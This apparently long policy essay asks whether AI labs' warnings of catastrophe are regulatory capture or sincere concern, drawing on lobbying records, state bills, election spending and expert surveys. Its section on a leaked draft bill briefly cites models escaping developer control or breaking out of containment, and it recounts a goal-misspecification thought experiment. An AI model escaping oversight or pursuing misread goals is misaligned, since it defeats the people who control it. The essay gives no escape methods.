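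David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge on 14 October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published an essay calling modern AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark argued that companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's fears. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

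Clark called the attack perplexing. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025) also reports that he compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine. In a statement later that month, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not supported California's new AI law, SB 53, until its drafters exempted all but the biggest developers. He also listed at length the company's services to the Trump administration. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks's argument if somebody else had made it.

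The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. On *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture and said that the company wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, moved ahead.

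Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, took Amodei's side, comparing AI rules to restaurant health inspections. Inspections are easier for a chain to cope with than for a family café, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with inspections. The comparison is less reassuring than Kahn suggests, because a café costs far less to open than a company that trains the most advanced models. The need for computing power already limits that business to a few firms, and Amodei himself says that AI tends to concentrate economic power.

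Sacks thinks Anthropic wants a strict regulator that would burden its rivals. Jensen Huang's charge is almost the opposite. He thinks the companies want a new regime that would weaken the laws already binding them, and Hong reported him saying that they are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". A company could want both, by asking for light federal rules that also replace stricter state ones.

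### What the companies asked for

The actions of large AI companies over the last three years are better evidence of what they want than the speeches are. If they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they should have supported the strictest bills, but they mostly opposed them.

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of this claim in the United States. The 2024 bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, and the legislature made many of them. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

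SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety protocols, and it protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

| Subject | Anthropic | Other companies and investors |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it |
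| SB 53, California (2025) | Supported it once it exempted smaller developers | OpenAI accepted it after it passed |
| EU AI Act | Signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI in 2025 | Large US companies asked in 2023 for looser rules on general-purpose AI; OpenAI and Google signed the 2025 code, Meta refused |
| Federal override of state laws | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025; proposed overriding some of them in 2026 | Leading the Future, a political group that AI investors fund, campaigns for a single federal standard |
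| Models that anyone can download | Wants rules that leave room for them but address their particular risks | Sacks and Andreessen say strict rules would crush them |
| Chip exports to China | Wants tighter limits | Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued for looser ones |

In Europe the companies asked for less regulation. Schneier and Sanders describe large US companies pleading to keep general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, out of the strictest part of the EU's AI Act. Such an exemption spares the biggest developers the law's costs and leaves those costs to the smaller firms that build on their models.

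The law gives the charge more support when it comes to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run or alter the model. Many start-ups build on these models instead of paying Anthropic or OpenAI. A rule requiring every developer to be able to switch off a dangerous model could be far harder on open-weight developers, who can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In The Blaze, the software engineer Charles Wilcox (2026) argues that these models are Anthropic's "worst nightmare" because its business depends on customers paying for access to closed ones. He is right about the commercial interest, but someone with no financial stake in Anthropic might also want special rules for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once their weights are public.

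The same overlap appears in the debate over limits on chip exports. Amodei has lobbied the Commerce Department, testified to Congress and compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Export limits hold back the Chinese laboratories that make the best open-weight models and compete with Anthropic on price. But someone who feared that an authoritarian state might get powerful AI first would also ask for them. Nvidia loses sales under the limits, so Huang's motives for opposing them are similarly ambiguous.

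### The bill that leaked

After lawmakers in Washington asked Anthropic what its ideas would look like as a law, the company circulated a draft to a few congressional offices in the autumn of 2026. Politico reported this on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their most advanced models, publish the findings and pay outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft applies only to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

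The government's power to stop a model would be narrow. Commerce would be the only federal agency able to suspend one, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model was about to cause a foreseeable disaster, with over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that these limits would exclude fraud and any danger that threatened only a few lives.

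The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of SB 53. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

Safety advocates were angrier about the draft than the company's usual opponents were. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, found a clause that seemed to stop states from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. He also noted that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm a shutdown would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concluded that the law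 would make it even harder for a court to stop an AI that threatened everyone.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favourable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than any other leading laboratory had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. He thought one weakness was understandable, because a president who disliked an AI company could abuse an emergency power to shut it down. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But Bullock was surprised that the evaluators would need no government licence, because evaluators who compete for the laboratories' business will be tempted to offer the easiest audit.

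Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. He said the company had copied the thresholds from California law, would rewrite the clauses on state powers, and had preserved the states' common law on liability in the draft. He also pointed to two provisions added since the summer. One would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and the other would require companies to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), thezvi welcomed the power over internal use but objected that the attack on Hugging Face, the incident that had alarmed everyone, would fall well below the threshold for stopping a model.

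The draft counts against Sacks's claim, because a company trying to burden its competitors with paperwork would not exempt nearly all of them or make the regulator so weak. Huang's version fits the evidence better. Anthropic was asking for relief from state AI safety laws, though not from liability, which is what Huang's remark most naturally suggests. OpenAI also sought relief from existing law when it lobbied that summer for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. Laboratories may need that protection to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. It would also help companies that wanted to agree on prices or on how fast to compete, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

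### Lobbying and election money

In the third quarter of 2023, Anthropic, which had only recently registered to lobby, reported spending at least $50,000, while Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Nvidia, which counts its spending under a different legal definition, reported $2.15 million. Each figure was the company's highest to date. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) also cites an estimate by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight that the three had spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

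These sums show that the companies care about the rules, but not which rules they want. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* names some of the subjects they lobbied on. Anthropic's included children's online safety, chip exports and a bill to make data center developers pay their own electricity costs, and Nvidia's included export controls and competition policy. Google, which says much less about catastrophe, regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, so a company's lobbying budget has little to do with how often it warns.

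Lobbyists and policy experts cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) think the industry wants influence in Washington to prevent regulation and win government support. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that the companies had already failed to persuade Congress to ban state AI laws.

The elections of November 2026 are more informative, because the companies and their investors paid for both sides. Two networks of political committees did most of the election spending on AI. Public First supports stricter rules, and Leading the Future supports light federal ones.

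| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Anthropic, Amodei, other advocates of AI safety | Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
| Money raised | $80 million, half from Anthropic | $125 million |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
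| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | At least 41 of 48, many in safe seats |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and the sums raised from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Bores, a state legislator who lost his race, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report major incidents. Leading the Future had picked him as its first target a year earlier. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) report in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal standard to replace state laws.

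Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit arm of Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The condition has limited force, because if Anthropic's money pays for a group's research and staff, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

Meta put $65 million into committees that favour light regulation and then took back $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Brockman cancelled a further $25 million for Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races, and thinks the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.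 One of Leading the Future's largest efforts, backing the South Carolina Senate candidate Darline Graham, failed in a strongly Republican state.

Public First also helped to elect Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic therefore funded a group that was helping Wiener into Congress while Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a draft that would override most of SB 53. Bores, for whom Public First had spent $15 million, publicly attacked the draft. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* identifies federal override of state law as a main point of dispute between the groups.

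### Telling capture from concern

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 policy experts about what capture by the AI industry would look like in the United States. The experts' main worry was the reverse of Sacks's. They mostly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 described companies influencing which subjects reached the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. These are expert opinions, not measurements of what companies achieved, and the paper predates the fights of 2025 and 2026.

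Most of the industry's behaviour fits their worry. The leading developers other than Anthropic opposed or merely tolerated the state bills, and investors spent more than $50 million to elect candidates who favour light regulation. The White House accord also fits, since it relies on the companies to supervise themselves. Anyone who believes that a handful of large companies invented a danger to obtain strict laws has to explain why most of them fought the laws.

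Anthropic's support for SB 53 is good, though not conclusive, evidence against the claim that it wants to burden start-ups, because the company held back its support until the bill exempted them. Stigler observed that small firms usually get favourable treatment from politicians. For example, oil import quotas let the smallest refineries import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent. A company that wanted a regulator for selfish reasons might accept an exemption for small firms to get the regulator created, and hope that it would later extend its reach.

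Anthropic's main rivals are also too big to be exempt. Google can absorb the cost of a safety law at least as easily as Anthropic can, so such a law would give Anthropic no advantage over its most direct competitors.

Some behaviour fits regulatory capture and sincere concern equally well, such as seeking limits on chip exports, the antitrust request and support for rules that bind everybody. A company that sincerely feared the technology would support such rules because it would not want to slow down alone while others overtook it. The leaked draft could have come from a company protecting its business from regulators, or from one that feared a hostile president and asked for what it thought a Republican Congress would pass. The draft's critics reply that a company which expected its own products might kill everyone would have accepted the risk of a stronger regulator, and they have the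 better argument on that point. Cimino has promised to revise the draft, which gives Anthropic a chance to answer them.

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence for separating the explanations, since a memo estimating how many competitors a bill would ruin would be hard to reconcile with innocent motives. Lawsuits may bring some to light, and the Federal Trade Commission has already demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. An economist could also test Sacks's claim about start-ups. SB 53 took effect in 2026, so the number of new AI companies in California, and the money they raise, could be compared with those in states that have no such law. A law that exempts these companies should have almost no effect on them, so a clear drop would support Sacks's claim.

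The most useful test is how Anthropic responds to proposals that would hurt Anthropic in particular, such as a law letting the government choose the company's evaluators, a low threshold for stopping a model, or a power to limit how fast the company trains new ones. A company using safety as a pretext would have little reason to accept any of these. In 2027 Congress will probably consider bills that would place evaluators inside the laboratories, and Anthropic will have to publicly support or oppose them.

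## The warners' answer: independent concern, early concern and costly acts

People who fear an AI catastrophe have answered these accusations at length. The bluntest answer is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) published five weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He writes that this argument, unlike many about AI, isn't hard to settle, because the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are plainly false. He argues that experts with no tie to a big AI company worry as much as those with one, and that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", as the public's distrust of the companies shows. The record supports his first two reasons only in part.

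### Worried people outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has asked researchers about the future of AI since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the survey's answers, which were collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research, such as the NeurIPS conference. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

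The 2023 survey round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about catastrophe, chosen at random. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks the same about the next 100 years, and the third asks only about disasters that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. The wording has hardly changed between rounds.

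| Subject | Answers in the 2024 round |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, general version | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| The same, all three versions together | 51% of researchers gave at least 10%; 26% gave at least 25% |
| Research on AI safety | 72% want more, or much more |
| The pace of AI that would make them most optimistic | 34% faster, 29% as now, 34% slower |
| Serious worries for the next 30 years | 83% false information, 77% mass manipulation of opinion, 46% a powerful AI with badly set goals |

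The median of 10 percent matches the bottom of the range that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave in September 2026, but he was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The survey's general question has no deadline and also counts a permanent loss of power, so a researcher could answer 10 percent while expecting most people to survive. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

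Nine out of ten people didn't reply, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. In *FAQ*, Grace defends the method using the 2023 round, in which 15 percent replied. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else that year, so people with a cause to promote didn't produce the 2023 result. Her check doesn't cover the rise to 10 percent a year later.

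Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The objection about framing has some support. When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main one. Portfolio reasonably notes that someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about everyday problems. But someone who firmly believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction would probably mention it, so many answers to the criticized survey may be quick guesses rather than settled beliefs.

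The survey's first round is better evidence against the charge of self-interest than its latest one. In 2016, AI Impacts heard from 352 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was already 5 percent. OpenAI was then only months old and had no product to sell, and Anthropic didn't exist, so the fear was common among researchers before either company could profit from spreading it. The later rise is harder to interpret, because by December 2024 researchers had heard two years of warnings from company heads and had also seen AI improve very quickly.

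The survey doesn't fully support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The nonprofit Palisade Research has interviewed current and former employees of those companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff and people with something to say are over-represented.

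Other expert estimates are lower, or concern smaller disasters. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But they counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina did that much damage. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century near 3 percent.

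Alexander also points to the three "godfathers" of modern AI, who shared the Turing Award. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about AI risk. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years before leaving in 2023. The mistake does little harm to the argument, because Hinton's warnings became much stronger after he left the company that might have gained from them. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who dismisses warnings because of a financial interest would have to dismiss LeCun's reassurance too.

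Lina Khan may be the clearest outsider. She chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and was one of the large technology companies' main opponents in government. In 2023 she put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 15 percent. She has no technical expertise in AI, but her warning can't plausibly be dismissed as advertising for OpenAI.

### What the founders said before they had companies

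Alexander traces Dario Amodei's concern to 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, joined a discussion that day with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's head Luke Muehlhauser, graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), an edited transcript, shows that Amodei came as a critic. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy.

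Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is supposed to make people happy but learns to count smiling faces, and so fills the universe with pictures of them. According to MIRI (2014), Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it shouldn't be too hard to look inside a question-answering AI and see what it was doing. In the transcript, Amodei doubts that an AI which used opaque methods to recognise images "would necessarily be dangerous", though he readily agrees that an error in a system that rewrites itself could change its purpose.

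Alexander's claim that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies is therefore too strong for Amodei in 2013. He took the subject seriously when few scientists did, and he had no financial reason to, but he was much less alarmed than he is now. An accuser can reply that his alarm grew along with his fortune, but it also grew along with AI's abilities. In 2013 no AI system could hold a conversation or break into another company.

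The record from 2017 is stronger. Amodei was then an ordinary researcher at OpenAI. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast that July, he said he worked mainly on safety, in a team that so far included only him and Paul Christiano. He feared companies would neglect safety in a race to build AI first, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Alexander quotes *The New Yorker* on an early presentation in which Hedley proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. This is close to the plan Amodei published in September 2026, in which companies cooperate first and governments make agreements later.

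OpenAI trailed Google in 2017, and a company that is behind can gain from an agreement that slows everyone down. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the most commercially minded person in the room, didn't see any such advantage. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how the company would raise more money and win. This is some evidence that the plan wasn't a commercial trick.

In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he testified to Congress in 2023, OpenAI had a successful product and needed billions of dollars, but he left that threat out and listed dangers such as disinformation and lost privacy. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,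 recounts this history. Altman hadn't dropped the subject, since he signed the extinction statement two weeks after testifying. But if talk of extinction were a reliable way to raise money, he would have had good reason to use it more as OpenAI grew.

The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. Zuckerberg, at least, expected warnings to be bad for business. In *Genius Makers*, the reporter Cade Metz describes Zuckerberg inviting Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

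Early concern refutes the simplest version of the charge, that companies invented the danger to sell a product they already had. It is weaker evidence against a subtler version, because some of the people who feared AI most founded the companies that now dominate it, so their belief and their financial interest have the same origin. A reader within the AI safety community, replying to Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a 2023 forum thread, wrote that the community had "created the AGI race" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly everything).

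Amodei had noticed in 2017 that safety work could also be good for business. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him, records his view that the research most valuable for safety also helps to solve today's problems. That overlap could be a good reason to do the research, and it could also earn a lot of money. Someone who sincerely holds a belief may still repeat it more often, or more dramatically, because it pays.

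Frightened people had other options besides founding a company, though. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. Neither has a share in an AI company to defend, and both still warn of catastrophe, in more extreme terms than Amodei does.

### What people give up to warn

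Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign exit papers that asked him to promise not to criticise the company. Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. After journalists exposed the demand, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take back anyone's shares, so as far as is known he did not lose the money. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. His willingness to risk the shares is good evidence that he believes this, because someone who does will care less about money he may never spend.

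Coxon's case is similar. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that become theirs over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars' worth. But Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, so he still gains if AI companies do well. His warning would make those shares worth less if anyone acted on it.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment. He later estimated about a 50 percent chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

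People who resign can also gain a platform, as Coxon's huge audience showed. Some people may value influence more than money, and a former insider with a large audience can turn it into a career. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. But people who resign can't count on an audience. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and most newspaper readers have never heard of him. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* gives O'Callahan's resignation a few lines.

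Resignations show that some employees are sincere, but they are weak evidence of how common their view is, because researchers who think the danger is small have no reason to leave or to speak publicly about it. The sincerity of employees who stay is easier to question. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that listeners should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

Mowshowitz draws another argument from the same interviews. Former employees are more likely to talk than current ones, because companies, especially Anthropic, discourage staff from discussing extinction in public. He argues that a company that wanted to spread fear as marketing would not keep its most frightened employees quiet. This is a good argument against the idea that any alarming statement helps sales, but a weaker one against the idea that a company wants to control the message. A founder's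 letter about handling a dangerous technology responsibly may attract investors, while an employee saying that the company is gambling with people's lives probably won't.

Anthropic's position has also hurt it in Washington, through the Pentagon ban and the forced suspension of its best models. Only some of this harm came from warning about catastrophe. The Pentagon ban followed a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, including for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company can lose government contracts over principles that have nothing to do with extinction.

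Amodei mentions none of these costs in his own answer to the charge of "doom marketing". In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, he said that he always discusses remedies, from tax policy to new kinds of jobs, and blamed social media for cutting his remarks into three-second clips that look like a stunt. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no doom is coming", but that he was as worried as before. He was mainly defending his prediction that AI would eliminate many office jobs, which Jensen Huang had called ridiculous, so he hardly addressed the claim that AI could kill everyone. His complaint about the clips is fair, because his longer writings do pair each danger with a remedy, though one remedy they imply is that a careful company such as Anthropic should be among the leaders.

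### Warning and building at the same time

The accusers' best evidence is what the companies do. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not, and it has kept releasing stronger models. Vitalik Buterin, who has given a fortune to the campaign against existential risk, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it is natural to ask whether people who sincerely expect AI to destroy the world, and are still building it at full speed, belong to a death cult.

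Buterin was answering Alexander's defence of such people in *Against SURA* (2026). "SURA" stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that a worried company should stop building and a worried employee should quit, whatever everyone else does. Alexander prefers a global pause. If governments won't agree to one, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be as far ahead as possible. A company with a six-month lead could then stop for nearly six months, use its most advanced models to work out how to control the next ones, and release its system just before reckless competitors caught up. If the careful company had stopped years earlier, the reckless ones would be ahead and nobody would have those six months to work on control.

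Buterin replies that in practice this is the same as the nationalist plan Alexander would reject, since both require the good side to get powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could simply stop. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Kokotajlo says senior people at the laboratories see themselves as the good side and believe things would be worse if they stopped.

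Kokotajlo's description means that hypocrisy isn't needed as an explanation, but it isn't reassuring. The belief that the world is safer if one's own company wins is very convenient for people who own shares in it, and they would find it hard to notice if the belief were false. Alexander's plan at least provides a way to check, because a company that stays ahead for the sake of safety must at some point use its lead to accept a delay that its competitors don't.

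Anthropic has made a small start. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train, and six weeks is short for a company whose chief executive says that safety is falling behind. In an essay published the same day, he called for testing by government agencies or evaluators they license, a government power to block training as well as release, and a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. These proposals are much stricter than the draft bill that leaked in October and would bind Anthropic as much as any other developer, but they will cost the company something only if it lobbies for them.

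Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on the American right, treats the new essay as more of the same. It argues that any outside evaluators would come from a movement controlled by Anthropic's founders, investors, friends and relatives, so the company would in effect regulate itself and its competitors. The ties are real. Karnofsky, who called the 2013 meeting, later ran Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the work on AI safety, and then joined Anthropic. The transcript that Alexander offers as proof of early concern also shows how long these people have known each other.

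### The statement against Anthropic

The safety movement attacked Anthropic in the week of its share sale, which would be unlikely if the company controlled the movement. On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the Center's 2023 statement on extinction. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers. The Center's newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

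Tegmark runs the Future of Life Institute, which he founded with Anthropic's early backer Jaan Tallinn. Both men fear AI, but they disagree about the company. Campaigners gain donations and influence when people fear AI, but a campaigner who does not criticize Anthropic loses credibility with supporters who want it to stop. Amodei needs investors, customers and laws the company can work under. Campaigners and Amodei can give the same warning about extinction and want opposite responses to it.

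Not all of the signers warn of catastrophe, however. Pinker has long argued that fears of AI wiping out humanity are overblown, and some signers want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words without agreeing on whether the words are true. The Center may not be neutral either, because its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's xAI, a rival of Anthropic. That could explain why he was eager to criticise Anthropic, but not why a thousand other people signed. Anyone who attributes Amodei's warnings to Anthropic's share price needs a different explanation for the Center's warnings, because the people behind them were willing to see that price fall.

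## The case that AI's gains dominate its risks

People can be sincere about a danger and still be wrong about it. Those who hold the dominant-upside view think the warners are wrong, whatever their motives, and that slowing AI down would itself do harm. Marc Andreessen gave the fullest version of the case in 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*. Jensen Huang repeated much of it in speeches and interviews in September 2026, and Andrew Ng has argued along similar lines for about a decade. Put together, their reasons form one argument:

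1. AI multiplies what each person can produce.
2. Earlier technologies that did this raised incomes without ending work.
3. AI's harms are specific, and engineers and existing laws can deal with them.
4. Forecasts of catastrophe have no scientific basis.
5. Delay costs lives, income and national position.

If all five premises are true, governments should write few new rules for AI and let companies build it quickly. Andreessen goes further and calls developing AI "a moral obligation".

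### More output from each person

Andreessen argues that smarter people tend to do better at school, at work and in health, and that without intelligence everyone would still be living in mud huts. AI can add to human intelligence, so it should improve whatever intelligence improves. He imagines a patient tutor for every child and a research partner for every scientist. Some of his figures are careless. He says people have raised their standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates imply that average world income rose about sixteenfold between the year 1 and 2008. His argument still holds with the smaller figure, because a sixteenfold gain is enormous.

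Ng calls AI "the new electricity", meaning that it will change almost every industry. Huang told a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 2 September 2026 that "we're all just gonna be supercharged" (IANS, *AI will not wipe out jobs*, 2026).

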